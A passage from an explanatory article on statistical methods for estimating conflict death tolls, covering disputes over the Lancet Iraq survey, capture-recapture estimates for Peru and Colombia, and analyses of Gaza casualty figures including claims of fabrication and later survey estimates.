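- **National average:** (4.71 + 10 × 1.29) / 11 = 1.60

The survey would find a risk of 4.71 when the average was 1.60, so its estimate would be about three times too high. Dividing 601,000 by three gives about 200,000, which is within the family survey's range.

However, Onnela and colleagues judged these numbers plausible from maps and the general pattern of attacks, and didn't measure them on the streets the doctors had visited. If half the population lived within reach and the danger there was only twice as high as elsewhere, the survey's estimate would be too high by a factor of just 1.3, and the corrected total would still be about 470,000.

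According to the companion report, every household had an equal chance of selection, but that doesn't fit the procedure in the *Lancet* paper. Burnham later said the teams had also included residential streets that didn't cross a main street, a step missing from the paper.

Burnham and colleagues also answered the suspicion of a biased sample by pointing to their smaller 2004 survey, which had used satellite positioning to choose its sites. That survey estimated 98,000 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the pre-war rate, and the 2006 survey estimated 112,000 for the same period. But the 2004 estimate had an interval of 8,000 to 194,000, so a wide range of 2006 results would have been consistent with it. Spagat's maps also show that the 2004 survey's clusters lay along a few major roads, with none in seven provinces, so the two surveys could have agreed because they shared an error.

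### Missing methods and suspicious data

The list of streets and the method the teams used to draw it up could have settled much of this argument. In February 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham after an eight-month inquiry. According to the History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths*, he had refused to disclose "basic facts" about the research. A writer at ZNetwork (2009) called the censure highly unusual because Burnham wasn't a member of the association.

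Later that month, Burnham's university, Johns Hopkins, barred him from leading research on human subjects for five years. Spagat explains that the survey had collected information that could identify the people interviewed, although Burnham had promised an ethics board that it wouldn't. The university stood by the survey's results, according to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009). Neither penalty shows that the total was wrong, but the refusal to explain the sampling left outsiders unable to tell whether the sample was biased.

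Spagat went further in 2010, arguing that some of the data were probably invented. Straight Statistics' *How many have died in Iraq?* summarises his nine arguments, which include large differences from other sources in the scale, location and timing of deaths. He accepted that a few of the anomalies could be due to chance but thought it "extremely unlikely" that all of them were. The journal invited Burnham and his co-authors to reply, but they did not. According to Spagat, Johns Hopkins never investigated the accusation.

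*How the Pentagon is hiding the dead*, a hostile account from Age of Transformation, objects that the anomalies depend on using Iraq Body Count as the benchmark. The objection is fair for some of the comparisons, especially as Spagat had also published with a member of Iraq Body Count's staff. A badly chosen sample could also produce many of the same differences, even if no interviews were invented.

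### A later survey with a lower total

In 2011 Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 1,976 households in 100 clusters across Iraq. They attributed about half a million deaths to the war. That figure is weaker support for the *Lancet* survey than it may appear, because it covers eight years instead of just over three and includes excess deaths from disease and other non-violent causes.

Spagat calculated 200,000 violent deaths by June 2011 from the households' reports, with a range of 140,000 to 270,000. Counting only deaths with certificates gave 140,000, as did separate questions about brothers and sisters. The number of people killed by 2011 can't be smaller than the number killed by 2006. Yet the lowest figure in the *Lancet* survey's interval is 426,000, and even a method designed for small, uneven samples lowers it only to about 293,000.

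So at least one of the surveys must be badly wrong, or both ranges must have missed the truth. Families that had died out or fled abroad couldn't be interviewed in 2011, so the later survey probably missed some deaths. But the Iraq Family Health Survey, which covered five times as many households as the *Lancet* survey, also found far fewer deaths. So did the Iraq Living Conditions Survey of 2004, which covered 21,668 households and estimated 24,000 war-related deaths in roughly the first year of the war. The *Lancet* survey implies about 90,000 for that period.

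Together with the implied totals, these surveys make 601,000 violent deaths very unlikely. They don't establish the true number, or whether the excess came from the choice of streets, invented interviews or something else. Burnham's team did share some of its data, which is how Spagat found the 24 deaths in July. The street lists would have shown whether the teams had left out the back streets, and the interview forms whether those 24 people died in one explosion. With certificate numbers, someone could have looked for the deaths in the offices that had registered them, but the published procedure was to record only whether a family had a certificate.

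## Peru and Colombia: estimating the dead whom no list recorded

The Iraq surveys estimated deaths from a sample of households, whereas the investigators in Peru started from names. Between 1980 and 2000 the Peruvian state fought Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, mostly in poor and remote parts of the Andes. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission received reports of about 24,000 people killed or disappeared. Earlier estimates of the total ranged from 23,000 to 35,000, but in August 2003 the commission published an estimate of 69,280.

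### Six databases and 24,692 names

Ball, Asher and colleagues describe in *How many Peruvians have died?* (2003) how they reached this figure. They had six databases, from the commission's interviews, the national ombudsman, the Red Cross and three Peruvian human-rights organisations. They kept only records with a full name, and they standardised surnames with several spellings, such as Llanque and Yanque. Two teams then decided separately which records referred to the same person, and agreed 94% of the time.

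With six lists, a person could appear on any of 63 combinations of lists, and many of these combinations had no one in them. Ball and colleagues therefore merged the four smallest databases into one, which left three lists with a total of 24,692 different people. The chance of a death being recorded varied from place to place, so they divided Peru into nearly 60 areas and estimated the unrecorded deaths in each.

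The 95% interval for the national total ran from 61,007 to 77,552. Ball and colleagues attributed 31,331 deaths to Shining Path, 20,458 to the state and 15,967 to others, including unknown perpetrators. They estimated the total separately, so the three figures don't add up to it exactly.

### What a third list adds

A third list gives some evidence of how strongly the other two depend on each other. The table shows the 11,564 recorded deaths that the sources attributed to the state.

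| Commission | Ombudsman | Human-rights groups | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1,184 |
| yes | yes | no | 554 |
| yes | no | yes | 627 |
| no | yes | yes | 1,140 |
| yes | no | no | 3,888 |
| no | yes | no | 1,639 |
| no | no | yes | 2,532 |
| no | no | no | ? |

Ball and colleagues used log-linear models, which build up the logarithm of each count from separate terms:

log(expected count) = u + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc

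The terms a, b and c apply to people on the commission's, the ombudsman's and the groups' lists, respectively. The interaction term ab applies only to people on both the commission's and the ombudsman's lists. A positive value means that those two lists share more names than they would by chance. For people on no list, every term drops out except u, so u is the logarithm of the number of people missing from all three lists.

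Seven counts are just enough to work out these seven terms. An eighth term, abc, would allow the dependence between two lists to differ between people on the third list and people not on it. The counts can't determine that term, so analysts usually make the identifying assumption that it is zero.

Among people on the ombudsman's list, the odds ratio θ between the other two lists is (1,184 × 1,639) / (554 × 1,140), or 3.07. If θ is also 3.07 among people whom the ombudsman missed, then:

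number on no list = 3.07 × 3,888 × 2,532 / 627 ≈ 48,200

Lum and Ball's correction for American police killings has the same form, but they had to take θ from other countries.

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy show that a weaker assumption is enough. Two of the lists need to be independent only among people missing from the third. There are three ways to choose the two lists, and each gives a different estimate.

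| Assumption | On no list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman and groups independent among people the commission missed | 3,640 | 15,204 |
| Commission and ombudsman independent among people the groups missed | 11,503 | 23,067 |
| Commission and groups independent among people the ombudsman missed | 15,701 | 27,265 |
| θ the same on and off the third list | 48,243 | 59,807 |

All four versions reproduce the seven counts exactly, so tests of fit cannot distinguish them. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues criticise analysts for comparing models by fit when the models also differ in what they assume about unrecorded people. Knowledge of the sources can rule out some assumptions. For example, the first row is hard to believe because the ombudsman and the human-rights groups both concentrated on abuses by the state.

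These national totals are only illustrations, since they ignore the differences between areas. In each area, Ball and colleagues chose among seven simpler models with at most two interaction terms. They rejected models that fitted badly and models that fitted suspiciously well, since a very close fit may just reproduce accidents in the data.

### Shining Path's victims by subtraction

This method did not work for Shining Path because 95% of its recorded victims appeared only on the commission's list. Only two people were on both of the other lists but not the commission's. If θ is assumed to be constant, the national counts give an estimate of about 143,000 unrecorded victims. If the matching had failed to link the records of one of those two people, the estimate would have been about 295,000.

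To estimate Shining Path's victims, Ball and colleagues instead subtracted their estimate of the state's victims from their estimate for the state and Shining Path combined. The combined counts were large enough to model, but they mixed two groups of victims that the sources had recorded very differently, which can make the estimate too high.

Suppose the state and Shining Path each killed 1,000 people. The commission records 20% of the state's victims and 50% of Shining Path's, while human-rights groups record 50% of the state's and 5% of Shining Path's. Among the victims of each side, being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other. The combined lists have 700 and 550 names, with 125 in common, so the two-list formula gives 3,080 deaths instead of 2,000. The estimate for the state alone is correct, so subtracting it from the total attributes all the excess to Shining Path,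 for an estimate of 2,080 deaths. With three lists, interaction terms can remove some of this error, but there is no way to tell from the data whether they have removed enough.

The economist Silvio Rendón made this objection in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012). He estimated about 28,000 deaths in all and attributed 60% of them to the state. Researchers have since identified 34,962 victims through record linkage, so if the linkage is right, his total was too low.

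### The dispute of 2019

In a 2019 article in *Research and Politics*, Rendón estimated Shining Path's victims directly, without subtraction, and arrived at 18,341. His new total was about 48,000 deaths, and he attributed more of them to the state than to Shining Path. That reversed what may have been the commission's most important statistical finding.

Two of the 2003 analysts, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied in the same journal in March 2019 (HRDAG, *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru*, 2019). They argued that 18,341 was impossible because it was lower than the number of Shining Path victims already documented. Their new source was a government list of 20,468 victims compiled between 2001 and 2006.

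With that list included, the sources name 17,687 people as victims of Shining Path, slightly fewer than Rendón's estimate of 18,341. Calling that estimate "impossible" therefore depends on another 3,216 people whose killers the sources don't identify. If Shining Path killed 655 of them, about a fifth, the estimate is too low. Shining Path probably killed about 1,900 of them, according to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019).

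The overlap between old and new sources is better evidence against the estimate. The older databases name 9,336 victims of Shining Path and the government list names 12,442, with 4,090 in common. The two-list formula gives:

9,336 × 12,442 / 4,090 ≈ 28,400

If only 18,341 people had died, just 654 would be missing from both lists, compared with about 10,700 if the lists were independent. The odds ratio would have to be 0.06, meaning that people on one list were far less likely than other victims to be on the other. Some dependence of that kind is possible, for example if families who had spoken to the commission didn't register again, but this much is hard to believe. Rendón's figure could also be right if the matching had missed about a third of the people who were on both lists.

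Manrique-Vallier and Ball also found selection bias in Rendón's method, according to *Peruvian Truth and Reconciliation Commission’s Conflict Mortality Study*, a repost of their article. Such a bias can arise when lists are small. Two independent lists that each contain 10 of an area's 100 deaths have no names in common about a third of the time, and the simple formula then gives no estimate. When the lists overlap, the estimate is 100 for one shared name, 50 for two, 33 for three and so on, with an average of about 79. An analyst who uses only the areas that yield an estimate will therefore tend to underestimate the total.

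The new figure of 17,687 counts only known victims, while the commission's 31,331 is an estimate of all victims, known and unknown. In his rejoinder, Rendón pointed out that the new figure was much closer to his own estimate than to the commission's. But an estimate barely above the count would mean that almost every victim had been found, even though the same sources had taken two decades to document this many.

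His other complaint, that subtraction sometimes produces a negative number of killings, is correct. Ball and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2003. They switched to the second-best model in four cases, and in two others they replaced an impossibly low result with the number of documented deaths. Such results indicate that the estimates are noisy and are a good reason to distrust the figures for individual areas, but they don't show that the national figure was too high.

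Ball and colleagues had also compared their estimate for Ayacucho, the worst-hit department, with the censuses of 1981 and 1993. They took the 1981 population, added children born since, and subtracted normal deaths and migration:

503,392 + 182,420 − 47,136 − 114,000 = 524,676

The 1993 census found 492,507 people, so 32,169 were missing. The capture-recapture estimate for the same years was 24,237 deaths, which Ball and colleagues called a reasonable lower limit. That conclusion depends heavily on the migration figure. They had no migration data for 1982–1987, which included some of the most violent years, and assumed that 9,500 people left each year. If another 2,700 a year had fled, migration would account for all the missing people.

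### One model, two totals

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues later re-estimated the whole toll using seven lists. They had to rebuild the government list from published PDFs because the original database was lost. All three researchers had worked on the 2003 estimate, so the new one is not a fully independent check on it.

Their new method, a latent-class model, assumes that victims belong to several hidden classes. Within each class, being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on another, but the classes differ in how likely each list is to include them. One class might consist of well-known town residents and another of villagers whom only the commission reached. The model estimates the number of classes and their sizes from the data. It also estimates who was responsible for the deaths with no known perpetrator, assuming they resemble other deaths that appear on the same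 lists.

Dividing the country into 12 regions reduced the estimate of the state's victims from 33,840 to 17,621, not counting deaths with no known perpetrator. The three researchers later split some regions further. To avoid choosing boundaries that gave a result they liked, one of them drew the boundaries without seeing the results, while the other two ran the calculations.

The researchers used a Bayesian analysis, first specifying how plausible different values were (the "prior") and then updating this with the data. They tried two priors for the chance that a list includes a given victim. The diffuse prior treated every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible in most regions, while the conservative prior mildly favoured higher chances.

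| | 2003 estimate | 2019, conservative prior | 2019, diffuse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shining Path | 31,331 | 33,736 | 34,267 |
| State | 20,458 | 22,331 | 29,391 |
| Total | 69,280 | 58,234 | 65,958 |
| 95% interval for the total | 61,007–77,552 | 56,741–61,289 | 61,462–75,387 |

The two intervals from 2019 don't overlap, although they come from the same data and the same model. Each allows for chance but not for the choice of prior. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend the lower total. In some regions where the lists shared few names, the estimated number of deaths had grown without limit under the diffuse prior until they adjusted it.

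Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues identify a deeper problem with models of this kind. The observed counts can determine the number of unrecorded people only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Seven lists would therefore allow at most three classes, but the model can use more. With more than three classes, more data may not bring the estimate closer to the truth.

The estimate for Shining Path is much steadier than the total. It stayed near 34,000 under both priors, and even the crude two-list calculation gives 28,400. It is less certain that Shining Path killed more people than the state. The probability is practically 100% with the conservative prior but about 90% with the diffuse one, because the state's figure is uncertain.

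### Colombia's half a million dead

In November 2026 HRDAG announced an estimate for a much larger conflict, the one in Colombia. *Counting Conflict-Related Homicides in Colombia from 1985–2018* (2026) estimates that between 565,200 and 639,900 people were killed in connection with the conflict. The statistician Maria Gargiulo led the study, which grew out of a joint project with Colombia's Truth Commission and its special court for war crimes. More than 40 organisations had supplied over 110 data files with nearly 13 million records.

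Nobody could match that many records by hand, so the team trained a model on hand-labelled pairs. The model used more than 115 comparisons of names, dates, ages and other details, including how names sound and whether someone had entered a date in the wrong order.

Gargiulo (2025), in *From disparate lists to population estimates*, distinguishes unrecorded victims from two other kinds of missing data: identifiers that would link records of the same person, and details missing from the records of known victims. The most important missing detail was whether a killing was related to the conflict, since autopsy and court records also cover ordinary murders. This was unknown for 17% of the homicides (Farcomeni, 2026, *Smoothed population size estimation of human rights violations in Colombia 1985–2018*). The project predicted the missing details from the other details 100 times, producing 100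 slightly different datasets.

Farcomeni's own estimates typically varied by only about 400 deaths between these datasets, which suggests that random variation in the predictions had little effect on them. But all 100 datasets rest on the assumption that killings with missing details resemble others with the same known details. If officials tended to leave the perpetrator field blank when soldiers were the killers, for example, every dataset could be wrong in the same direction.

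In 2022 the Truth Commission reported 450,664 documented killings and said the total could reach 800,000, well above the new range. The documented count has hardly changed and is 441,869 in the latest public data. Nearly all of the difference is in the estimate of unrecorded deaths, which was as high as 350,000 in 2022 and is now between about 123,000 and 198,000.

The 2022 project also used latent-class models, according to HRDAG's *Analyzing patterns of violence in Colombia using more than 100 databases*. Farcomeni warns that estimates from such models can change substantially when an analyst removes a single list. Different choices of lists may well explain much of the fall, though we can't confirm this from the totals alone.

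### A minimum that may be too high

Farcomeni used a method that is meant to give a minimum. In its simplest form it needs only the number of people on exactly one list (f1) and on exactly two (f2):

minimum total = number recorded + f1² / (2 × f2)

For Colombia, this gives 441,869 + 185,140² / (2 × 92,071), or about 628,000. After allowing for differences by sex, year and department, Farcomeni arrived at 642,964, with an interval of 640,943 to 644,986. This minimum is higher than the top of HRDAG's range, so either at least one result is wrong or the two studies counted somewhat different deaths.

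The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many lists a person would be on if there were many lists and each had a small chance of including them. If some victims are harder to record than others, the formula gives too low a total, which is why Farcomeni treats the result as a minimum. But the total can also be too high if a few large lists supply most of the names. The formula gives 731 deaths instead of the true 500 for the newspaper and church lists in the first capture-recapture example, where 230 killings were on only one list and 60 were on both.

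Colombia had 34 lists, which makes the formula more suitable, but the counts still don't look like a Poisson distribution. From the numbers on one and two lists, we would expect about 30,500 people on exactly three, but there were 90,997. Farcomeni's method calculates the missing number without using the people on three or more lists. This limits the effect of the poor fit but doesn't prove that the result is a true minimum.

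### Reporting a range of assumptions

Another approach is to publish a total for each plausible degree of dependence between the lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues did this for the 1999 war in Kosovo, where four lists named 4,400 dead civilians. They thought it plausible that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists, both drawn from interviews, were independent. The organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither had tried to avoid or seek out people who had spoken to the other.

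That assumption gives 9,691 deaths. The usual assumption for four lists, which sets only the interaction among all four to zero, gives 16,941. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the first because the second requires judging whether ratios of odds ratios should be equal, which hardly anyone could do from knowledge of a war.

Human Rights Watch had chosen some areas because refugees reported abuses there, so its list might overlap with the other more than chance would produce. The researchers therefore repeated the estimate with stronger dependence:

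| Odds ratio θ between the two lists | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 9,691 | 8,074–11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738–12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568–13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636–15,249 |

If θ lies between 1 and 1.43, between about 9,700 and 12,900 people died, plus or minus the uncertainty from chance. A reader who thinks the dependence was stronger can see which way the total would move. The range is reliable only if the limits on θ are, and those limits have to come from knowledge of how the organisations worked.

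If nobody can defend any limits, the only figure left is the number of different people on the lists. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019) explain in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* that pooled records with the duplicates removed support only a minimum. Even this minimum depends on accurate record linkage. The Peruvian government's list contained 619 duplicates, and missing them would have added 619 deaths that never happened.

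## Gaza since 2023: suspicious patterns in official totals and the later estimates

The argument over Gaza's death toll began during the war, whereas researchers estimated the tolls in Peru and Colombia after most of the killing was over. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. The Gaza Ministry of Health, which is part of the Hamas government, published a running total of Palestinian deaths that had passed 30,000 by March 2024. That month the statistician Abraham Wyner argued in *How the Gaza Ministry of Health Fakes Casualty Numbers* (2024), from the figures alone, that the ministry had made them up.

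### Fifteen days of figures

Wyner used the ministry's figures from 26 October to 10 November 2023, when it published a daily total and separate numbers for women and children. This gave him 15 daily increases. He treated everyone who was not a woman or a child as a man, and he found five things suspicious:

- The total rose by an average of 270 a day, give or take about 15%, and a graph of it looked like a straight line. Wyner expected some days with twice the average and others with half.
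- Heavy bombing should kill more women and more children on the same days, but the two daily numbers were almost unrelated.
- On days when more women died, fewer men did. The chance of so strong a relationship arising by accident was below one in 10,000.
- On 29 October the number of dead men fell by 26. On three other days hardly any men died, and those days had the three highest numbers for women.
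- The ministry said that about 70% of the dead were women and children, while Hamas admitted losing 6,000 fighters, or about 20% of the total. That left only 10% for all the other men in Gaza.

He concluded that the ministry had probably chosen each day's total arbitrarily, assigned about 70% of it to women and children, split at random, and counted the rest as men. He called the evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, and acknowledged that no verified daily counts existed for comparison.

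### Why the line looks so straight

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech, replied on his blog within days. Outside the Beltway's *Are Hamas Death Figures Fake?* quotes his calculations of R-squared, the share of the variation in a set of points that a straight line accounts for. An R-squared of 1 means every point is on the line. The daily increases had an R-squared of 0.233, so they were far from regular. When Pachter added them into a running total, as Wyner's graph did, the R-squared was 0.999.

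The decimals of π, which behave like random digits, show the same effect. Multiplying each of the first 15 (1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3) by 14 and adding 198 gives numbers from 212 to 324, with an average of 270 and a standard deviation of 40. Treated as daily counts, these numbers have an R-squared of 0.26, but their running total has an R-squared of 0.999.

This happens because the running total climbs by about 4,000 in 15 days, and the daily ups and downs are tiny by comparison. For n independent daily counts with average μ and standard deviation σ, the part that the line fails to explain is roughly:

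1 − R² ≈ [σ² × (n² − 4) / 15] / [μ² × n × (n² − 1) / 12]

With n = 15, μ = 270 and σ = 40, that is about 0.001. Pachter also simulated counts with ten times the variance of the real ones and still got an R-squared of 0.99. We should therefore expect a straight line from almost any series of this kind, real or invented.

His reply leaves open whether the daily counts varied too little. If people had died independently of one another, the standard deviation would have been about 16 (the square root of 270). The actual figure was 42, well above that minimum and about what independent strikes that each killed six or seven people would produce. Wyner expected more variation because the bombing was heavier on some days than on others. But the daily increases depend on when reports reached the ministry, and a backlog could have smoothed them out.

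### How 26 men came back to life

The odd figures for men need a different explanation. A commenter on Pachter's post, whom Outside the Beltway also quotes, pointed out that the ministry did not publish a number for men. It could add deaths to the total as soon as a hospital reported them, but it had to identify the bodies before adding to the numbers for women and children.

Suppose 60 men, 60 women and 80 children die on each of two days. On the first day the ministry adds all 200 deaths to the total but has identified only 30 of the women and 40 of the children. Subtracting the identified women and children from the total gives 130 men. On the second day the ministry adds the next 200 deaths and catches up on identification, which adds 90 women and 120 children. Subtraction now gives −10 men. The delay in identification alone makes the first day show few women and many men, and the second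 day show many women and a drop of ten in the cumulative count of men.

Wyner's own theory can't explain the negative number of men. If the ministry had assigned about 70% of each day's total to women and children, some men would have been left over every day.

The delay explains less fully why the counts of women and children show no relationship. In the example, the two counts rise and fall together, so the ministry would have had to update them at different times, perhaps because staff had to look up ages in the population registry. The missing relationship could also be due to chance, since 15 days are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.4. Pachter did not rule out fabrication either, but he warned against reading much into any one oddity. He pointed out another, that the average of the 15 counts is exactly a whole number, which happens only about 7% of the time.

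Wyner was right to doubt the 70%. A January 2024 report by the analyst Gabriel Epstein had already concluded that the figures undercounted men, according to The Nation's *Don’t Believe the Conspiracies About the Gaza Death Toll*. Until May 2024 the United Nations repeated figures of more than 14,000 children and 9,000 women killed, which came from another Hamas body, the Government Media Office. It then switched to lower numbers from the Health Ministry, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. The new numbers covered only people whom the ministry had fully identified, PolitiFact explained, and the overall total stayed above 34,000. Critics nonetheless took the switch as an admission that the death toll was false.

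In a later household survey, women, children and people over 64 made up 56% of violent deaths, and men aged 18 to 64 made up the other 44%. Wyner had also suggested that most of the dead might be Hamas fighters, but men of that age would not have been a majority even if all of them had been fighters.

### Comparisons with staff records and names

In an early check on the total, Huynh, Chin and Spiegel (2024, letter to *The Lancet*) compared the ministry's figures with deaths among staff of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which kept its own record of staff deaths. The death rates were similar, so the researchers found no evidence that the ministry was inflating its numbers.

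The comparison works only if UNRWA staff faced about the same risk as everyone else. Wyner objected that some staff belonged to Hamas. If staff were twice as likely to die as other Gazans, a similar death rate in the ministry's figures would mean that the ministry had doubled the toll.

Figures for other occupations show how uncertain such comparisons are. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* counts 11 deaths among health workers in the first week of the war. If Gaza had 17,109 health workers, as the Palestinian statistics bureau reported, their risk was 0.64 times that of other adults. If it had 7,065, the Health Ministry's number, their risk was 1.53 times that of other adults.

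Lists of names allow a more direct test. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* reports that the ministry's list up to 30 June 2024 held 28,185 deaths, each with a name, sex, age and identity number. Israel keeps a copy of Gaza's population registry and could check the list for invented people. Spagat (2025), replying to a critic in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, wrote that the lists got worse in late 2023 and stayed poor for much of 2024, but that the latest ones were credible, though incomplete. A ministry official told Drop Site, in an interview that Zeteo quotes, that when a family reports a death that no hospital recorded, a committee that includes judges and prosecutors hears the family and two witnesses who are not close relatives.

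In January 2026 Israeli media reported that the military had accepted a toll of about 70,000, close to the ministry's 71,000 (Reuters, 2026). A military spokesman replied that the reports "do not reflect official data" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). The names make it very unlikely that the ministry invented the death toll as a whole, though they do not show that every daily figure from 2023 was right. Most of the later research examines how many deaths the ministry missed.

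### Three lists of the dead

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied capture-recapture to three lists to estimate deaths from injuries up to 30 June 2024. The first list came from hospital morgues. The second came from an online form, opened by the ministry in January 2024, that asked families for the dead person's name, age, identity number and place of death. The researchers compiled the third by hand from obituaries on social media. NZ Herald noted that obituaries often lacked some of these details, which makes matching harder.

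The researchers fitted several models of the overlaps, similar to the log-linear models used in Peru. Each model made different assumptions about which lists depended on one another. Averaging the models gave an estimate of 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877.

A simpler calculation points in the same direction. The 28,185 names on the ministry's list were 74% of its reported total. If that total had been complete, about 74% of the people in the obituaries should have been on the list. In fact 1,721 of 3,190 were, or 54%, according to a passage from the study that Airwars' *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* quotes. The two-list formula then gives:

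28,185 × 3,190 / 1,721 ≈ 52,200

This assumes that people with obituaries were as likely as other victims to be on the ministry's list.

The result depends heavily on which lists one compares. Brown (2025), in *Searching for High-Quality, Unbiased, Honest Statistical Research*, a sharp critique of the study, gives three versions:

| Lists compared | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Online form and obituaries | 44,130 |
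| Hospitals and obituaries | 52,034 |
| Hospitals and online form | 79,686 |

The highest estimate comes from the ministry's own two lists, which shared few names. Families may have been less likely to fill in the form if a hospital had already registered the death, which would make the estimate too high. The lowest estimate may be too low, since people who post obituaries online may also be more likely to fill in online forms.

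The study's 95% interval excludes all three of these estimates, and Brown objects that the researchers must therefore be confident that their own inputs are wrong. But the inputs are the names and overlaps, not these estimates, and the researchers used three lists so that they could allow for dependence between them. A more serious problem is that the lists don't determine which model to use. According to a later study of Gaza, the intervals from plausible models of these data ran from 47,457 to 88,332, a wider range than the averaged interval.

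Brown's objection about matching is more serious. Names were spelled differently across records, some of which were in English and others in Arabic. The researchers found 548 people in both the online form and the obituaries. If they missed another 90, including them would lower the estimate from those two lists from 44,130 to the ministry's total. Explaining the obituaries' overlap with the ministry's whole list this way would require about 650 missed matches, more than a quarter of the true number. Brown himself thought the official total could be much too low and was unlikely to be much too high.

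The overlap can't show whether the ministry's list contains invented names. DW reported that the study had found no extra names in the ministry's records, but many real victims had no obituary, so the lack of one doesn't show that a name was invented. Invented names would also make a capture-recapture estimate too high.

A letter to *The Lancet* from the anaesthesiologist Joel Zivot and colleagues, mostly about the laws of war, gave another reason the count may have been too high. According to JNS's *‘Evidence of bias’ in journal piece on Gaza war deaths, scholars say*, they noted that the study's death rates were three to four times as high for people over 60 as for children, and suspected that some of the older people had died of natural causes. In the household survey, people over 64 accounted for less than 4% of violent deaths, so removing all of them would hardly change the total.

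### Asking 2,000 households

The economist Michael Spagat, who had alleged that the *Lancet* survey of Iraq used invented data, led a survey in Gaza. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800.

Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households in one week, ten in each of 200 places. Fighting kept them out of the north, Gaza City and Rafah, so they looked for people from those areas in tents and shelters in Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, the two districts they could reach. In each household they first asked an adult to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each person. This order makes it harder to add a cousin or neighbour who died but lived elsewhere. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died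 violently.

The sample had too many men and too many small households, so the researchers weighted it to match the pre-war population, which lowered the estimate from 85,200 to 75,200. Each violent death in the Gaza sample represented about 190 deaths, compared with about 2,000 in the *Lancet* survey of Iraq, so a single bad cluster could distort the estimate less.

Some gaps in the survey would make its estimate too low. Nobody could report the deaths in a household with no survivors, and the researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. If the areas interviewers could not enter were more dangerous, the estimate would rise by 7% to 27% in the scenarios the researchers considered plausible.

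The survey also estimated 16,300 deaths from disease, accidents and other non-violent causes, about 8,500 more than normal. That is far below an earlier projection that such deaths could reach four times the number of violent ones. However, conditions got worse after the survey, and famine reached Gaza City in August 2025.

### Thirty-five per cent below, fifty-three per cent above

Both studies compared their estimates with official counts, and news reports often got the percentages wrong. The ministry counted 49,090 deaths in the survey period, 26,110 fewer than the estimate of 75,200. That gap is 35% of the estimate but 53% of the ministry's count. If an official count misses a share u of all deaths, the true number exceeds the count by u / (1 − u) of the count.

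| | Official count | Estimate | Count below estimate | Estimate above count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture, to 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 | 41% | 70% |
| Household survey, to 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 | 35% | 53% |

A Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald said the capture-recapture estimate was about 41% higher than the official count. The estimate was 70% higher, a difference of about 11,000 deaths.

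The official count also changed. Middle East Eye wrote that the ministry had reported 49,090 deaths on 5 January 2025, but Daily Sabah gave the ministry's total five days later as 46,006. The ministry must have later added about 3,000 deaths for that period, which is evidence that the earlier count was incomplete, whichever estimate is closer to the truth.

### Two unusual survey teams

In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that published it. They could examine the work of individual interview teams because Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues had posted their data and code online in *Gaza Mortality Survey*.

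Zlochin wrote in The Jewish Chronicle that one team did 8% of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths. In one area it found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. The households it interviewed averaged 3.7 people, and only 28% of their members were children. In Gaza as a whole, households average 5.5 people and about half of their members are children. A second team found about twice as many deaths as the rest, and its households were even smaller, averaging 2.8 people.

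The survey paper had already reported that, without the first team, the estimate fell to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), which was still above the official count. Spagat and colleagues found that the team had worked in three shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and in five heavily attacked areas. Interviews gave similar results with and without a supervisor present. The researchers kept the team in the main estimate because they attributed the high number to chance variation in a random sample.

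That is a reasonable explanation for the deaths but not for the small households. If Zlochin took the household sizes from the lists of pre-war members, those sizes include the dead, so deaths can't have reduced them. Zlochin also objected that the paper never mentions that either team's households were unusual. In a reply he quotes, the researchers said the anomalies "were visible from early in the survey and actively discussed".

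Zlochin calculated that leaving out both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, which puts the official count within the margin of error. But a fall of a fifth would still leave about 60,000 violent deaths, over 20% more than the ministry had counted. The anomalies make the size of the undercount less certain, but the best estimate is still that the ministry missed some deaths.

According to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, the letter also argues that location data show interviewers stayed close to main roads and left out side streets. Spagat had made much the same objection to the Iraq survey. It probably matters less in Gaza, because about two thirds of the sample came from tents and shelters and had spent part of the war somewhere else, whereas the Iraqi families still lived on the streets where the danger was. A main-road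 sample could still be unrepresentative in other ways.

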